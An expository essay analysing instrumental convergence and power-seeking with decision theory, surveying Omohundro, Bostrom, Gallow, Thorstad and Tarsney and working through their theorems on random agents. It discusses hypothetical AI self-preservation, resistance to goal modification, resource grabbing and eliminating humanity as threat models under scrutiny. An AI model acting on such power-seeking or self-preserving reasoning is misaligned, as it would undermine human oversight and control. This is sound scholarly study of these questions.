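# Predicting an agent's choices without knowing its goals: decision theory and the pursuit of power

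## What does it mean to predict a choice without knowing the goal?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Decision theorists usually start with what the agent wants and believes, then calculate which option best serves its goals. Someone trying to predict the agent's behaviour, here called the forecaster, often doesn't know what the agent wants. The problem is how much of that behaviour the forecaster can still predict when only the agent knows its goals.

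You can sometimes predict a choice without knowing the goal behind it. If you offer a passer-by either ten pounds or twenty, with no conditions, you can predict that they will take the twenty without asking what the money is for. To predict whether they would choose twenty pounds or an opera ticket, you need to know something about them. Most of the interesting cases lie between these two.

Most of the attention to this problem has concerned artificial agents. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one could predict a very capable machine's behavior from the goal its designers built into it or, if it is a copy of a human mind, from that human's motives. A forecaster who knew neither could still look for reasons to act that the machine would have under nearly any goal. The same idea applies to other agents, and it can be examined with ordinary decision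 theory.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a final result. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of either of two outcomes. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery, with probability 1. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

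(Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. Evidential theorists use the probability of an outcome on the news that the agent has acted in a certain way, causal theorists the probability that the act would bring the outcome about. As Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, both camps want the agent to maximise a sum of this form, so the disagreement can mostly wait.)

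The numbers represent what the agent prefers and the odds at which it would trade one outcome for a chance of another. They need not measure pleasure or money. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so we can assign the worst outcome under discussion a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

An agent might face three possible outcomes, such as a promotion (*a*), the present job (*b*) and unemployment (*c*). Outcome *a* has utility 1, *c* has utility 0, and *b* has a utility somewhere between. The agent must choose between *b* for certain and an even chance of *a* or *c*. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent takes *b* if *u*(*b*) is above 0.5 and gambles if it is below.

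A forecaster who knows that *a* is the best of the three and *c* the worst therefore only needs to know whether the utility of *b* is above or below 0.5. The choice is the same whether it is 0.51 or 0.99, and however the agent values the thousand other outcomes that neither option can lead to. Infinitely many utility functions, belonging to agents with very different aims, satisfy *u*(*b*) > 0.5, and all of them yield the same choice. The threshold depends on the options, though. If the chance of *a* is raised to 90 per cent, the agent will take *b* only if *u*(*b*) exceeds 0.9.

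### Choices that lead to other choices

Most real choices are followed by further choices or chance events. Decision theorists represent them with a decision tree, a branching diagram with points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and final outcomes at the tips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) sets out this framework in a general form. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach, which may include choosing at random. Together, the tree and the strategy determine a lottery over the final outcomes. Any point in the tree can then be described by the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about from there. From here on, "position" means this set.

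A slightly different gamble shows how this works. The agent can still have *b* for certain. If it gambles instead, a fair coin gives it *a* on heads, but on tails it can now choose between *c* and a fourth outcome, *d*, with utility 0.4. The agent now has two strategies for the gamble, ignoring random mixtures. Picking *c* on tails has an expected utility of 0.5, as before, while picking *d* has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The agent will plan to pick *d*, so the gamble is worth 0.7 to it, and it will choose *b* only if *u*(*b*) is greater than 0.7. The forecaster's inequality is now *u*(*b*) > 0.5 + 0.5 × *u*(*d*), a single inequality with two unknowns, *u*(*b*) and *u*(*d*).

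The same tree shows the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake, and the utilities of the outcomes represent it. The agent in the example sets no such value on getting a second choice after tails. It values that position because *d* is available there, which makes reaching the position an instrumental goal. In Tarsney's framework an agent's instrumental goals just are its preferences among positions, and each position is worth as much as the best lottery still available from it. (This supposes that the agent expects its utilities to stay the same and expects to go on maximising.)

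The claim that an agent maximises expected utility is a substantive assumption. It leaves the agent's final goals open, since someone who wants to collect stamps and someone who wants to save whales can both satisfy it, but it restricts how they handle risk. For example, someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but would never give up *b* for a gamble between *a* and *c*, even at a million to one in favour of *a*, is not maximising the expected value of any utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has defended the assumption for capable agents by arguing that any agent who violates it is open to sure losses, which an optimisation process would penalise and so eliminate. The philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley dispute that argument. Tarsney is also sceptical of it, but uses the assumption because it is standard in the field.

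### The forecaster's ignorance

A forecaster who has no idea whether *u*(*b*) is above 0.5 can assign probabilities to the utility functions the agent might have. If the forecaster thinks every value of *u*(*b*) between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of preferring *b* to an even gamble. If the gamble offers *a* with a probability of only 10 per cent, that chance rises to 90 per cent, because nine-tenths of the possible values of *u*(*b*) are above 0.1.

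Two sets of probabilities are involved here. The 10 per cent inside the gamble enters the agent's own calculation and concerns what will happen in the world, while the 90 per cent is the forecaster's and concerns what the agent is like. The forecaster may give the agent a 90 per cent chance of choosing *b* even if the agent is quite sure of what it wants. Gallow explicitly uses one distribution for the agent's beliefs about how the world might be and another for "our" beliefs about the agent's desires. He also stipulates the decision the agent faces, including what each act might bring about and how likely the agent thinks each result is. He does this partly because he sees a natural way to spread probability over desires but not over all possible decisions. In this literature, then, the forecaster doesn't know the agent's goals but usually knows a great deal about its situation.

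The example treated every value as equally likely for convenience, but Tarsney assumes less. He requires that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leave the forecaster's probabilities unchanged (permutation symmetry), so that an agent with utilities 1, 0.3 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* is exactly as likely as one with 0.3, 1 and 0. He also gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, and none to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, on the ground that they have no goals and hardly count as agents. Gallow instead requires that the forecaster expect the same average utility from every possible way the world could turn out, consider a utility a given distance above that average as likely as one the same distance below it, and learn nothing about the agent's attitude to one such world from its attitude to another.

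A "random agent" is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from a distribution of this sort. Despite the name, the agent chooses at random only to break ties. The randomness in its utility function represents what the forecaster doesn't know.

### How strong a prediction?

Once we have assigned probabilities to an agent's choices, "we can predict that the agent will do *A*" could mean several things. The weakest is that *A* is more likely than chance, so that with *n* options its probability is above 1/*n*. Knowing this may add only a little information. If one option out of ten has a probability of 20 per cent, it is twice as likely as chance, but a forecaster who bets on it will still be wrong four times out of five. Gallow compares the way people choose numbers. Asked for a number between one and a billion, a person is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034,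 because people like round numbers, but nobody should expect to hear 500,000,000.

A stronger claim is that *A* is more likely than not to be chosen. When there are only two options, this is the same as beating chance, which is one reason why results about pairs of options can sound more impressive than they are. An option can be more likely than not to beat each alternative in a pairwise comparison and still be an unlikely choice from many options. The strongest claim is that the agent is nearly certain to choose *A*, in the sense that the utility functions that recommend anything else have a combined probability of zero.

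Tarsney also requires a prediction about random agents to hold under every distribution that meets his conditions, so a forecaster can't rescue it by picking a convenient one. How strong a prediction must be depends on what it is for. Tarsney remarks that an even chance that the first superintelligent machine would seek power is more than enough to worry about, but it would still be a poor basis for saying what the machine will do.

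### Instrumental convergence

The best-known attempt at such a prediction began with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would tend to improve themselves, keep their utility functions from being modified, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later statement of the argument, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so even a goal that seems limited to the chessboard gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

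Bostrom thought Omohundro's word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return serves a great many human goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. Bostrom's own thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The thesis can be used to predict what agents will pursue but not how, because, he cautioned, a very intelligent agent might use methods that would never occur to us. Power, meaning roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, has little explicit role in either man's paper. Later writers grouped these goals under power because survival, money and knowledge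 all seem to give an agent more of it.

Bostrom's sentence infers from the claim that power and resources would be useful for an agent to have that the agent is likely to pursue them. Much of the recent criticism starts with this inference. Gallow separates the two claims, as does Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Gallow uses himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway.

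Suppose, with invented numbers, that his utility is 0.9 with the fortune, 0.6 in his present life, and 0.5 after a failed attempt. If the attempt has a one in five chance of succeeding, its expected utility is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. This is less than 0.6, so he does better to stay as he is. He can therefore consistently prefer being rich to his present life and still decline to pursue the fortune.

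In Thorstad's example there is no risk of failure, and the conclusion still holds. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. These are other final goals of the agent, and the forecaster is supposed to predict the choice without knowing them.

Bostrom does qualify this point often. He allows that a technology's benefits have to be weighed against its drawbacks, and that agents without an easy way to gather resources may find it not worth the effort. But his statement of the thesis leaves these qualifications out, and they are easy to lose in discussion. Gallow notes that people often say an agent "will be incentivised" to get something, which can mean either that the thing would be good for the agent to have or that pursuing it would be rational.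 A forecaster needs evidence that pursuing it would be rational, but evidence that it would be good to have is much easier to find. Something good to have is also rational to pursue when the agent is certain to get it, gives up nothing for it, and doesn't mind what it has to do to get it.

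## What follows if the agent could want anything at all?

When we predict that a passer-by will take a twenty-pound note rather than a ten, we assume that more money is useful to him whatever he wants. We also assume, less obviously, that apart from the money he doesn't mind which note he takes. If he thinks twenties are unlucky, or wants to seem modest, taking the ten may suit him better. A utility function can easily represent these preferences by giving a higher number to "took the ten and has ten pounds" than to "took the twenty and has twenty pounds".

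Any behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. Its twitching maximises expected utility if its utility function returns 1 whenever it does what it in fact does in each situation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could also always have a utility function that ranks its actual history of behaviour above every other. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used this observation to argue that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense.

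The assumption of expected-utility maximisation seemed earlier to exclude a person who would never give up *b* for a gamble between the better *a* and the worse *c*. But it excludes her only if *a* counts as the same outcome however she gets it. If "*a*, won in a gamble" is a separate outcome that she dislikes, she is maximising expected utility.

None of this helps the forecaster, because nobody could write down the twitching creature's utility function before observing its behaviour. If an agent may care about its own acts, assuming that it maximises expected utility does not by itself rule out any behaviour. The forecaster can still predict something only if some utility functions are more likely than others, or if one act is optimal under more of them than another is.

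### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow makes the difference precise with two terms adapted from the statistician Leonard Savage. A decision is small-world if some outcome could follow from more than one available act, and grand-world otherwise. The simplest way to make a decision grand-world is to include the chosen act in each outcome, since "has ten pounds, having taken the ten" can't follow from taking the twenty.

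His Proposition 1 covers both kinds. If two acts *A* and *B* give different probabilities to the outcomes, infinitely many utility functions favour *A* and infinitely many favour *B*. The proof is short. Since the probabilities differ, *A* must make some set of outcomes more likely than *B* does. Give every outcome in that set a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. If *A* leads to the set with probability 0.7 and *B* with probability 0.4, then *A* has an expected utility of 0.7 and *B* of 0.4. To favour *B*, pick a set that *B* makes more likely. (Gallow gets his infinity by replacing 1 and 0 with any two unequal numbers, which strictly speaking only rescales the same preferences. But with three or more outcomes you can also nudge their utilities separately without upsetting the result, and that yields infinitely many agents who really do differ.)

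Some acts can't be the single best option, whatever the agent wants. Suppose an agent can have *a*, *b* or *c* for certain, or can draw lots among the three. The expected utility of drawing lots is an average of the three utilities, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. So no utility function makes drawing lots better than all three certain options. An agent that is indifferent between the prizes might draw lots, but a forecaster who gives such indifference a probability of zero can be practically certain that the agent won't, even without knowing its goals.

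It holds only in the small world, though. If the outcomes also include how the agent got its prize, an agent that likes surprises may value "*a*, by lot" more than "*a*, by choice". Proposition 2 generalises this by showing that, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many utility functions make that act better than all its rivals. Such a function can, like the twitching creature's, give one utility to every outcome in which the agent performs the act and a lower one to every outcome in which it doesn't.

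Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right setting for the debate about powerful machines, although he notes that many earlier formal treatments used small ones. His example is a machine that most wants to calculate the digits of π and could pause to use humanity's atoms for its own purposes. Someone estimating how likely it is to do so should allow for the possibility that it would rather keep calculating. People have suggested to him in conversation that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be so small for a superintelligent agent that it would hardly hesitate. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about its goals.

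He also says that the first two propositions do not undermine instrumental convergence. Its defenders claim that agents are likely to pursue certain means, which can be true even though infinitely many possible agents would not.

### Why any two acts are equally likely to win

The forecaster needs a probability distribution over utility functions to say what is likely. Gallow wants one that doesn't favour any kind of goal, since he grants for the sake of argument that a very intelligent agent could want anything. The forecaster doesn't know the utilities of the possible outcomes, which we can call *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Gallow's three main conditions are that these utilities all have the same expected value, μ, that each is distributed symmetrically about μ, and that they are independent of one another.

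He also adds a technical condition that the probability for each *u* is smoothly spread, which makes exact ties between different acts negligible. When all these conditions hold, he calls the agent's desires "sampled randomly".

Proposition 3 is that, under these conditions, the agent is as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*, for any two acts with different expected consequences, in small worlds and grand ones. Gallow proves it with characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but you can see why it is true without them. Each possible agent has a mirror image, whose utility for each outcome is the same distance from μ on the opposite side. Symmetry and independence require the forecaster to consider the two agents equally likely. If *A* has higher expected utility than *B* for one agent, *B* has higher expected utility than *A* by the same amount for the other,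 so the two preferences are equally likely overall.

An earlier forecaster, who knew that *a* was the best outcome and *c* the worst, gave the agent a 90 per cent chance of preferring *b* to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of *a* and otherwise *c*. A forecaster who didn't know this would have to give equal weight to agents for whom *c* is best and *a* worst. Those agents choose *b* only 10 per cent of the time, because the gamble gives them a 90 per cent chance of *c*. Together the two groups choose *b* half the time.

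If the passer-by's outcomes record which note he took, and his desires are sampled in this way, the chance that he takes the twenty falls to 50 per cent. The same is true of the choice between staying alive and dying, or between robbing a bank and staying at home, if each option is a single act with fixed probabilities. The first prediction was easy because the forecaster knew that having twenty pounds is much like having ten pounds and then some more. The independence condition leaves out this information, so the agent's opinion of one outcome is no guide to its opinion of the other.

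### Three acts or more

When the agent has three acts to choose from, each still has an even chance of beating any one of the others, but the three are not necessarily equally likely to be best. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. If an act has one certain outcome, that average is a single draw from the forecaster's distribution and can easily be very high or very low. If an act has many possible outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel, so the average is usually near μ. Similarly, one die shows a six fairly often, but ten dice almost never average six.

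An act needs an unusually high expected utility to be the best, which favours the act whose expected utility varies most. To turn this into a theorem, Gallow also assumes that the utilities of all outcomes follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with variance σ². If an act leads to the outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the variance of its expected utility is σ²(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). The standard deviation is therefore proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This root is 1 for an act whose outcome is certain, and 1/√*N* for an act that divides its probability evenly over *N* outcomes. Gallow says that an act with a higher root "leaves less up to chance". According to Proposition 4, the less an act in a grand-world decision leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be the best, other things being equal. It is also more likely to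 be the worst.

The size of the effect can be calculated for a grand-world decision with three acts, where *A* has one certain outcome, *B* has two equally likely outcomes, and *C* has four. With σ² set to 1, the variances of their expected utilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. *A* is best if the differences *A* − *B* and *A* − *C* are both positive. Each is positive half the time, but they tend to be positive together, because if *A* has a higher expected utility than *B*, then *A*'s expected utility is probably high, which makes it more likely to exceed *C*'s too. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation *r*, the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π).

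The differences *A* − *B* and *A* − *C* share only *A*, so their covariance is the variance of *A*, which is 1. Their variances are 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 and 1 + 1/4 = 5/4. Their correlation *r* is therefore 1/√(3/2 × 5/4), or about 0.73, and the chance that *A* is best is about 38 per cent. The same calculation for the other two acts gives the rest of the table.

| Act | Equally likely outcomes | Variance of expected utility | *r* | Chance of being best |
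|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 38% |
| *B* | 2 | 1/2 | 0.47 | 33% |
| *C* | 4 | 1/4 | 0.26 | 29% |

Gallow reports the same three percentages for his own illustration, but doesn't state its variances. If all three acts left the same amount to chance, each would have a probability of one third. So *C* leaves a good deal more to chance than *A*, and a forecaster who bets on *A* is still wrong more than 60% of the time.

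The forecaster could rule out drawing lots in the small world, but not in a grand world with normally distributed utilities. There, drawing lots has a variance of 1/3, compared with 1 for each of the three certain acts. The same formula, adapted for three rivals, gives it about a 19 per cent chance of being best, the lowest of the four acts.

Gallow's Proposition 5 also gives a lower bound: any given act in a grand-world decision with *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. This result needs only the original conditions, not the bell curve. An act has an even chance of beating each of its *n* − 1 rivals. If these comparisons were independent, its chance of beating them all would be exactly 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Beating one rival makes beating the next more likely, so the true chance can't be lower. The bound is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.2 per cent for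 ten, so it guarantees little when there are many acts.

Proposition 3 also implies an upper limit. To be best, an act must beat every rival, and it has only an even chance of beating any given one. So under Gallow's conditions, no act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being best, however the forecaster describes the options. We can conclude at most that an act's chance is greater than 1/*n*, not that the agent will more likely than not perform it, which is what a prediction of behaviour usually needs.

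### Does the bias favour survival or resources?

Gallow sees no reason to think that an agent leaning towards acts with predictable results will tend to protect itself or gather resources. An agent that makes itself more intelligent will go on to make choices it can't now foresee, so improving its own intelligence seems, if anything, to leave more to chance. And if the agent is new and disruptive, the future may be easier to predict without it.

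A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, applied the argument to other agents, asking whether eliminating people, who are unpredictable, would leave less to chance. Gallow answered that the argument concerns how predictable the whole of history is given the act, including the struggle to eliminate them. A plan to eliminate humanity might depend at every stage on how people respond, and people under attack may be harder to predict than people left alone. The reader wasn't persuaded, and thought that people often behave predictably and that a world with fewer of them would still be easier to control.

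Gallow's point is that we can't say in general whether the bias favours survival or wealth. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome for certain, while staying on leads to any of eight with equal probability. The sums of the squared probabilities are then 1 and 1/8, and in a choice among three or more acts the bias favours shutting down. But if the agent operates a dam and nobody knows what will happen once it stops, shutting down could have the lower sum. Nothing in the mathematics connects survival or wealth with a high sum, so Gallow is right that the bias lends Bostrom's list no general support. His guesses about intelligence and disruption also concern particular situations, and show only that the bias could count against the items on the list.

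Only uncertainty that differs from act to act affects the percentages in the table. Tomorrow's weather on another continent, for example, multiplies the number of possible outcomes for every act alike, so it shrinks all the sums of squares by the same factor and leaves the percentages unchanged. The forecaster must also describe all the outcomes in equal detail. If the forecaster listed eight versions of the future in which the agent survives but only one of the future in which it doesn't, survival would look chancy merely because it had been described more fully.

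### Aversion and attraction

Tarsney's theorems assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes, but he briefly considers an agent that also has preferences about its acts. He concedes that the forecaster could then no longer be certain of any choice, because the agent might always have an aversion to seeking power strong enough to outweigh anything the power could do for it. He thinks it may still be true that the agent is more likely to seek power than not. A forecaster who is ignorant of the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

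Suppose, for example, that seeking power would improve the agent's later prospects by 0.1, and that its taste for the act itself is equally likely to be anywhere from −1, a strong aversion, to +1, a strong attraction. The agent refrains only if its aversion is greater than 0.1, so it seeks power with a probability of 55 per cent. If its tastes range only from −0.2 to 0.2, the probability is 75 per cent. Because aversion and attraction are equally likely, the 0.1 advantage makes the agent more likely than not to seek power, but the probability gets closer to 50 per cent as the range of possible tastes widens.

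Proposition 3 gives exactly 50 per cent for a choice between two acts, and the 0.1 accounts for the difference. Tarsney's agent gains something from power apart from any taste for seeking it. Gallow's forecaster, looking at a single act whose outcomes have unrelated utilities, has no reason to expect such a gain. A defender of instrumental convergence therefore has to show where the gain comes from, and can't do so by pointing out that tastes cancel out.

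The cancelling also depends on our not knowing which way the agent's preferences lean. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is an aversion of this kind, but we know too much about people to think a stranger is as likely to enjoy robbing banks for its own sake as to be put off by it. Tarsney allows that we may likewise learn that artificial agents' values make them predictably disinclined to seek power. He also says that a full treatment of preferences about acts would need a paper of its own, so his remarks are better read as a conjecture than as a result.

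### What a one-off decision leaves out

A commenter on the draft raised the most serious objection to Gallow's use of these propositions, which was that none of his models contained anything like the acts on Bostrom's list. The commenter wrote that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, and that a one-off decision leaves no later choices to prepare for.

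This seems right. In a one-off decision, every act comes with fixed probabilities for its outcomes. But what happens after an agent acquires a fortune depends on its goals, since one agent would spend the money on stamps and another on saving whales. A forecaster who treats "acquire a fortune" as a single act with the same probabilities for both agents leaves out their ability to spend the money on their own goals, which was the only reason to expect both to want the fortune.

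Gallow replied that he had begun with the easy cases and that the results carry over. If the agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, the plan can count as a single act, and Proposition 3 then applies to any two plans. The commenter accepted this but said it answered the wrong question. A plan of a million small changes to the world is just as likely to be preferred as one that begins by improving the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Yet nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

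These two claims are compatible because many plans can share a first step. If three plans are equally likely to be best and two of them start in the same way, the agent has a two in three chance of starting that way. The ceiling of 50 per cent applies to whole plans, not to first steps. The commenter therefore suggested asking whether an agent with *n* possible first moves has a better than 1/*n* chance of making a particular one. Gallow's paper contains a result of this sort, a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. When the commenter pressed him about technology and resources, he said that this bias would work against the one against leaving things to chance, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

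The commenter then proposed a version with no uncertainty and the same number of available actions whether or not the agent improved its technology, so that neither bias could operate. They argued that improving it would still help, because each later action would do more, but under Gallow's conditions it wouldn't. If both first steps open up equally many histories, and the utilities of those histories are independent with the same distribution, the best history overall is equally likely to follow either step, however much each later action changes. Larger changes are an advantage only if the agent tends to value similar histories similarly, since an agent confined to small changes would then be choosing among histories it valued about equally. Another commenter thought we should expect real agents to value histories this way, and that the independence condition was therefore wrong.

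## When is one position better for every goal?

Someone who takes twenty pounds rather than ten can still do anything he could have done with ten, if necessary by throwing the rest away. So whatever he wants the money for, the larger sum can't leave him with worse prospects. This argument compares positions rather than single acts, so it doesn't apply to a one-off decision. Tarsney provides a framework for the argument.

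He assumes that there are finitely many possible outcomes, at least three, and that every decision tree is finite. The forecaster's distribution over utility functions must be what he calls "symmetric" (under permutations), "regular" (it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions) and "almost surely non-uniform" (it gives no probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes).

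### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney tests whether a ranking of positions is a convergent instrumental goal by imagining a random agent choosing between two positions, one ranked above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold under every distribution that meets his conditions.

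Weak convergence may therefore give the forecaster no better than even odds. Under strict convergence the odds are better than even, but by an unspecified amount. Only absolute convergence gives near certainty.

### Inclusion

In the simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that power in this sense, called inclusion, is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

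Suppose that position *P* offers only outcome *a*, while position *Q* offers a choice of *a* or *b*. An agent that likes *b* better than *a* strictly prefers *Q*. If ties in utility have probability zero, permutation symmetry implies that half of all random agents prefer *b*. The other half would pick *a* in either position, so they are indifferent between *P* and *Q* and toss a coin. A random agent therefore chooses *Q* with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. If the forecaster thinks that one agent in five values *a* and *b* equally, more agents toss the coin and the probability falls to 70 per cent.

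The general proof first shows that an agent can't lose by choosing the larger position, because that position also includes the agent's favourite lottery from the smaller one. It then shows that some agents gain.

With three outcomes, you can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. A position is then a region of the triangle. The region has no dents, because an agent that can reach two points can also reach any point on the line between them by randomising. A utility function gives a direction across the triangle in which expected utility rises. If the larger position contains a lottery outside the smaller region, a straight line can separate that lottery from the region. An agent whose expected utility rises at right angles to this line, towards the extra lottery, prefers that lottery to everything in the smaller region. Slightly different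 utilities would not change this preference, so a whole neighbourhood of utility functions shares it, and regularity gives that neighbourhood a positive probability.

How many agents gain depends on the forecaster's distribution over goals. Suppose one position offers *a* or *b*, and another offers both plus an even lottery between *b* and *c*. An agent gains from the lottery if it ranks *c* best and *a* worst, or if it ranks *c* best and *b* worst and *u*(*a*) is below 0.5 on a scale from *b* at 0 to *c* at 1. Each of these orderings has a probability of one in six, so between a sixth and a third of random agents strictly prefer the larger position. The rest are indifferent, and if they choose by coin toss, between 58 and 67 per cent of all agents choose the larger position.

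Adding an option does not always make a position larger. If the extra option had been an even lottery between *a* and *b*, no agent would have gained, because it could already toss a coin between them.

A position that wins every two-way choice can still be an unlikely pick from many. If there are eleven positions, five may offer only *a*, five only *b*, and one both. In a two-way choice against any of the others, the flexible position would attract 75 per cent of random agents. But when all eleven are available, an agent that prefers *a* is equally content with six of them, so it picks the flexible one only one time in six, as does an agent that prefers *b*.

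### Interiority

Many agents have no use for the extra lotteries in these examples. To find a kind of power that every agent wants, Tarsney requires the larger position to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. In the triangle, the larger region must surround the smaller one with a margin on all sides. Proposition 2 is that this kind of power, interiority, is absolutely convergent.

Suppose an agent faces an even lottery over three outcomes that it can't influence, and then gains the ability to move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. It will move the 0.1 from its worst outcome to its best, which lowers the probability of the worst from 0.333 to 0.233 and raises that of the best from 0.333 to 0.433. Its expected utility rises by 0.1 times the difference in utility between the two. An agent with the opposite preferences will move the 0.1 the other way and gain just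 as much, if each agent's utility is scaled from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Only an agent that is indifferent between all three outcomes gains nothing, and under Tarsney's conditions such agents have a probability of zero.

The general proof works the same way. The larger position leaves a margin around the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller position, so the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger position. The agent prefers the resulting lottery to every lottery in the smaller position.

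"Interior" here means interior within the set of all lotteries. The triangle is flat, so nothing in it would have an interior if we counted directions that point out of its plane. The triangle's edges still count as boundary, because a lottery on an edge gives some outcome zero probability, and no position can offer a lottery that gives that outcome less. For example, if an agent likes *a* best and can already have it for certain, more power won't benefit it.

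A position that is almost certain to beat each of ten rivals is also almost certain to beat all ten at once, so Proposition 2, unlike Proposition 1, is no weaker when the agent chooses among more positions. Neither proof uses permutation symmetry, which gave the 75 per cent in the first example, so both propositions still apply if a forecaster thinks some outcomes are more likely to appeal to the agent than others, as long as the other conditions hold.

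The converses also hold. If a position lacks even one lottery that its rival offers, a line separates that lottery from the position, and some agent prefers the rival. So a position is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when it includes the other. It is strictly better for every agent who isn't indifferent to everything exactly when it contains the other in its interior. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), a paper on inferring what people want from what they choose, counts one menu of lotteries as dominating another if every expected-utility maximiser who knows her own utilities, and isn't indifferent to everything, strictly prefers it.

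### Older theorems of the same form

Statisticians and economists had compared sets of opportunities in this way long before anyone applied the idea to artificial agents. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, as L. J. Savage had in 1954, that free information never has negative expected value for someone about to make a decision. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, explains that both proofs require the decision maker to learn something for certain and update by conditionalising, which means adopting the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that what she has learned is true. Graves extends the theorem to evidence that leaves her unsure.

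Suppose a closed box contains *a* or *c* with equal probability, and an agent can take either the box or *b*. If the agent can look inside first, it keeps both options and can also choose to take the box only if it holds *a*, or only if it holds *c*. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* would take *b* without looking and get 0.6. If it looks first, it takes the box when it holds *a* and takes *b* otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. An agent that likes *b* best, or least, gains nothing by looking because it will make the same choice whatever is in the box.

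Tarsney uses this reasoning to apply Proposition 1 to the search for information. An agent that learns something can always ignore it, so free information can't shrink its set of lotteries. He acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised, since it assumes that the information is free and that what the agent expects from each action before learning equals the average of what it will expect afterwards.

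His trees also give every chance event a fixed probability, which excludes a case Gallow describes. An agent that cares only about paperclips will later be able to hand one over. A perfectly reliable predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it is going to do so, and none otherwise. If the agent learns what the predictor did, it will see no reason to hand one over, so it should expect to have received nothing. If it is an evidential decision theorist and doesn't learn this, it will hand one over, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. If such an agent foresees this, it will give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told, and end up with 9 instead of none. Here the probability that the agent received the 100 depends on what it is going to do. Being free to ignore the information doesn't help, because the agent knows it would act on it.

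Good's theorem compares having some information with having none, while the statistician David Blackwell compared one source of information with another. He used "experiment" for any procedure whose results have different probabilities in different states of the world, such as a medical test. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) adopts a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who uses it can attain every pattern of expected losses across the states that she could attain with the other. This is the same inclusion condition as before, applied to sets of loss patterns instead of sets of lotteries.

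Suppose one test for a disease is right 90 per cent of the time and another is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor with the better test can imitate the worse one by reversing its result at random one time in eight, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. She can therefore achieve anything with the better test that she could with the worse one, whatever the treatment costs and however common the disease is.

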